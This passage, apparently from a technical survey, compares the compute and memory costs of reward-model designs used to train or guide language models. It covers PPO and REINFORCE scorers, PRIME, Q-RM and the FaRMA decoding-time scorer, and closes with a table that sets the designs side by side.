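| PPO with an ORM or Q-RM | 242 GB / 97 | 288 GB / 80 |
| PPO with a frozen log-ratio model | 382 GB / 167 | 304 GB / 88 |
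| REINFORCE with an ORM or Q-RM | 188 GB / 82 | 144 GB / 40 |
| REINFORCE with a frozen log-ratio model | 328 GB / 152 | 160 GB / 48 |
| PRIME | 1,308 GB / 362 | 272 GB / 72 |

With a 70-billion-parameter scorer, the extra pass that the log-ratio requires raises computation by 72% under PPO and 85% under REINFORCE. When the models are the same size, the increases are 10% and 20%. The extra computation is therefore a strong argument against log-ratios for the large scorers that Chen and colleagues prefer, but a weak one otherwise. All of these increases are small compared with the 12-fold reduction in samples that they report for Q-RM, although that figure comes from a comparison with a weak baseline.

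Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model alongside the policy takes much more memory. The reward model alone would need about 1,120 GB, while the eight GPUs on which Chen and colleagues trained their reward models had 640 GB in total. LoRA would greatly reduce the memory needed. PRIME avoided the problem in its main experiments by initializing all three networks from one 7-billion-parameter model.

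#### What PRIME adds to each step

The same method gives a rough estimate of PRIME's overhead. With checked answers as the only reward, RLOO can run with just the policy. At 8 billion parameters, it uses 8 units of computation to generate each token and 24 to train on it, for a total of 32. PRIME uses 72 units, which is 2.25 times as many, and a little more than twice the memory.

PRIME reached RLOO's training reward in 40% as many steps. By this count, each step takes 2.25 times as much computation, so PRIME's total is about 0.9 times RLOO's, or roughly the same. PRIME should compare better in elapsed time because it needs fewer steps and adds no text generation to each one. Generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the computation, since a model generates tokens one after another but can score or learn from all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

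#### Smaller and shared scorers

A 70-billion-parameter scorer may not be necessary. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with policies of both sizes, and each policy did better with the reward model of its own size. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 38.23% in mathematics with the smaller reward model and 37.46% with the larger one, while the 13-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.74% with the smaller and 44.31% with the larger. They suggest that rewards are more suitable when the policy and the reward model are built from the same starting model, because their output distributions are similar. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, too, larger reward models barely changed the policy's accuracy. Chen and colleagues recommend a large scorer for Q-RM, but they don't report how much accuracy a smaller one would lose with the same policy.

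Using one network for several jobs saves memory more directly, which gives joint designs an advantage. Yoon and colleagues describe Hydra-PPO, a 2023 method that combines several of PPO's models in a single switchable language model. But TCRM has a separate scoring head and also saved memory and time by acting as both reward model and critic, so sharing a network doesn't require tying rewards to a text generator.

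### Scoring candidates while the model writes

Developers can discard the scorer after reinforcement learning, but a scorer that guides decoding adds computation to every answer. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that most such systems call the scorer once for each candidate token. For example, after "4 × 3 =", the scorer has to process "4 × 3 = 12", then "4 × 3 = 14", and so on through the list of candidates.

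*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) reduces computation by using a causal scorer. Adding a token doesn't change the scorer's hidden states for the earlier text, so the system can store them and process only the new token. For a 100-token answer with 20 candidates at each position, reprocessing the answer so far for each candidate means processing 101,000 tokens in total, not counting the prompt. Storing the earlier states reduces this to 2,000. A scorer that can output a score for every possible next token at once processes only about 100.

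Log-ratio and other autoregressive reward models can do this, but the scores don't have to be probabilities. Rashid and colleagues' reward model, FaRMA, has a language model's architecture, with one output per vocabulary token, but trains only on reward losses. On a summarization dataset, it cut the average time per answer from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

FaRMA learns from preference pairs with two alternating losses. One is the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers. The other moves the score of a partial answer towards the highest score among its possible next tokens:

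$$V(y_{\le t}) \;\to\; \max_{a}\, V(y_{\le t}, a).$$

FaRMA finds this maximum in one pass, while a scorer with a single output would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

Rashid and colleagues use the maximum because an expected score depends on which model finishes the answer. In their example, one opening leads to answers worth 6 and −6 equally often, and another always leads to an answer worth 4. The expected scores are 0 and 4, so a scorer trained on expected scores ranks the second opening higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. FaRMA's target gives the first opening a score of 6.

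The drawback is that an ideal FaRMA would give 14 and 12 the same score in the pen problem. A writer who has just written "4 × 3 = 14" can still correct the slip and reach the right answer, so the best possible outcome is the same after either token. An expected score would separate them, at 0.05 for 14 and 0.95 for 12. Taking a maximum over a whole vocabulary also tends to select scores that are overestimated.

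A later comparison suggests that FaRMA, the faster scorer, doesn't produce worse text. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) tested three guidance methods with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar correction and rated the results with its own reward model. FaRMA averaged 3.53. ARGS and PARGS, which score candidates one at a time, averaged 2.98 and 2.96, slightly below the unguided model's 3.02. FaRMA's lead over PARGS was not quite statistically significant.

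Whether guidance takes less computation than reinforcement learning depends mostly on the scorer's size and the number of answers generated. TITA, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues built for models that read images, runs the generator and the scorer once each per token. Its 1.5-billion-parameter scorer adds about 21% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter generator. A 70-billion-parameter scorer guiding a 3-billion-parameter generator would multiply the computation by 24. With guidance, the developer never has to retrain the generator when preferences change.

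### The designs compared

The table counts only the networks and passes needed for scoring. Training with PPO adds a critic and usually a KL reference model, whichever design supplies the reward. "Yes" in the last column means a frozen scorer can also score text from other policies, provided they split text into the same tokens or the developer converts between the two vocabularies.

| Design | Labels | Scoring networks | Passes to score an answer | Reusable with other policies? |
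|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Answer pairs or checked answers | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Step-level PRM | Human step labels, as in PRM800K | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| TLCR | Answer pairs and a GPT-4 edit for each | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| RLMEC | Worked solutions and a sample of Claude 2 edits | 1 | 1, plus writing a correction for each wrong answer | Works best with a policy from the same starting model |
| Frozen log-ratio model | Answer pairs or checked answers | 2 | 2 | Yes |
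| PRIME | Checked answers in every round | 2, one of them in training | 2, plus an update | No, it follows one policy |
| Q-RM | Answer pairs | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| FaRMA, during decoding | Answer pairs | 1 | 1 for each token written | Yes |
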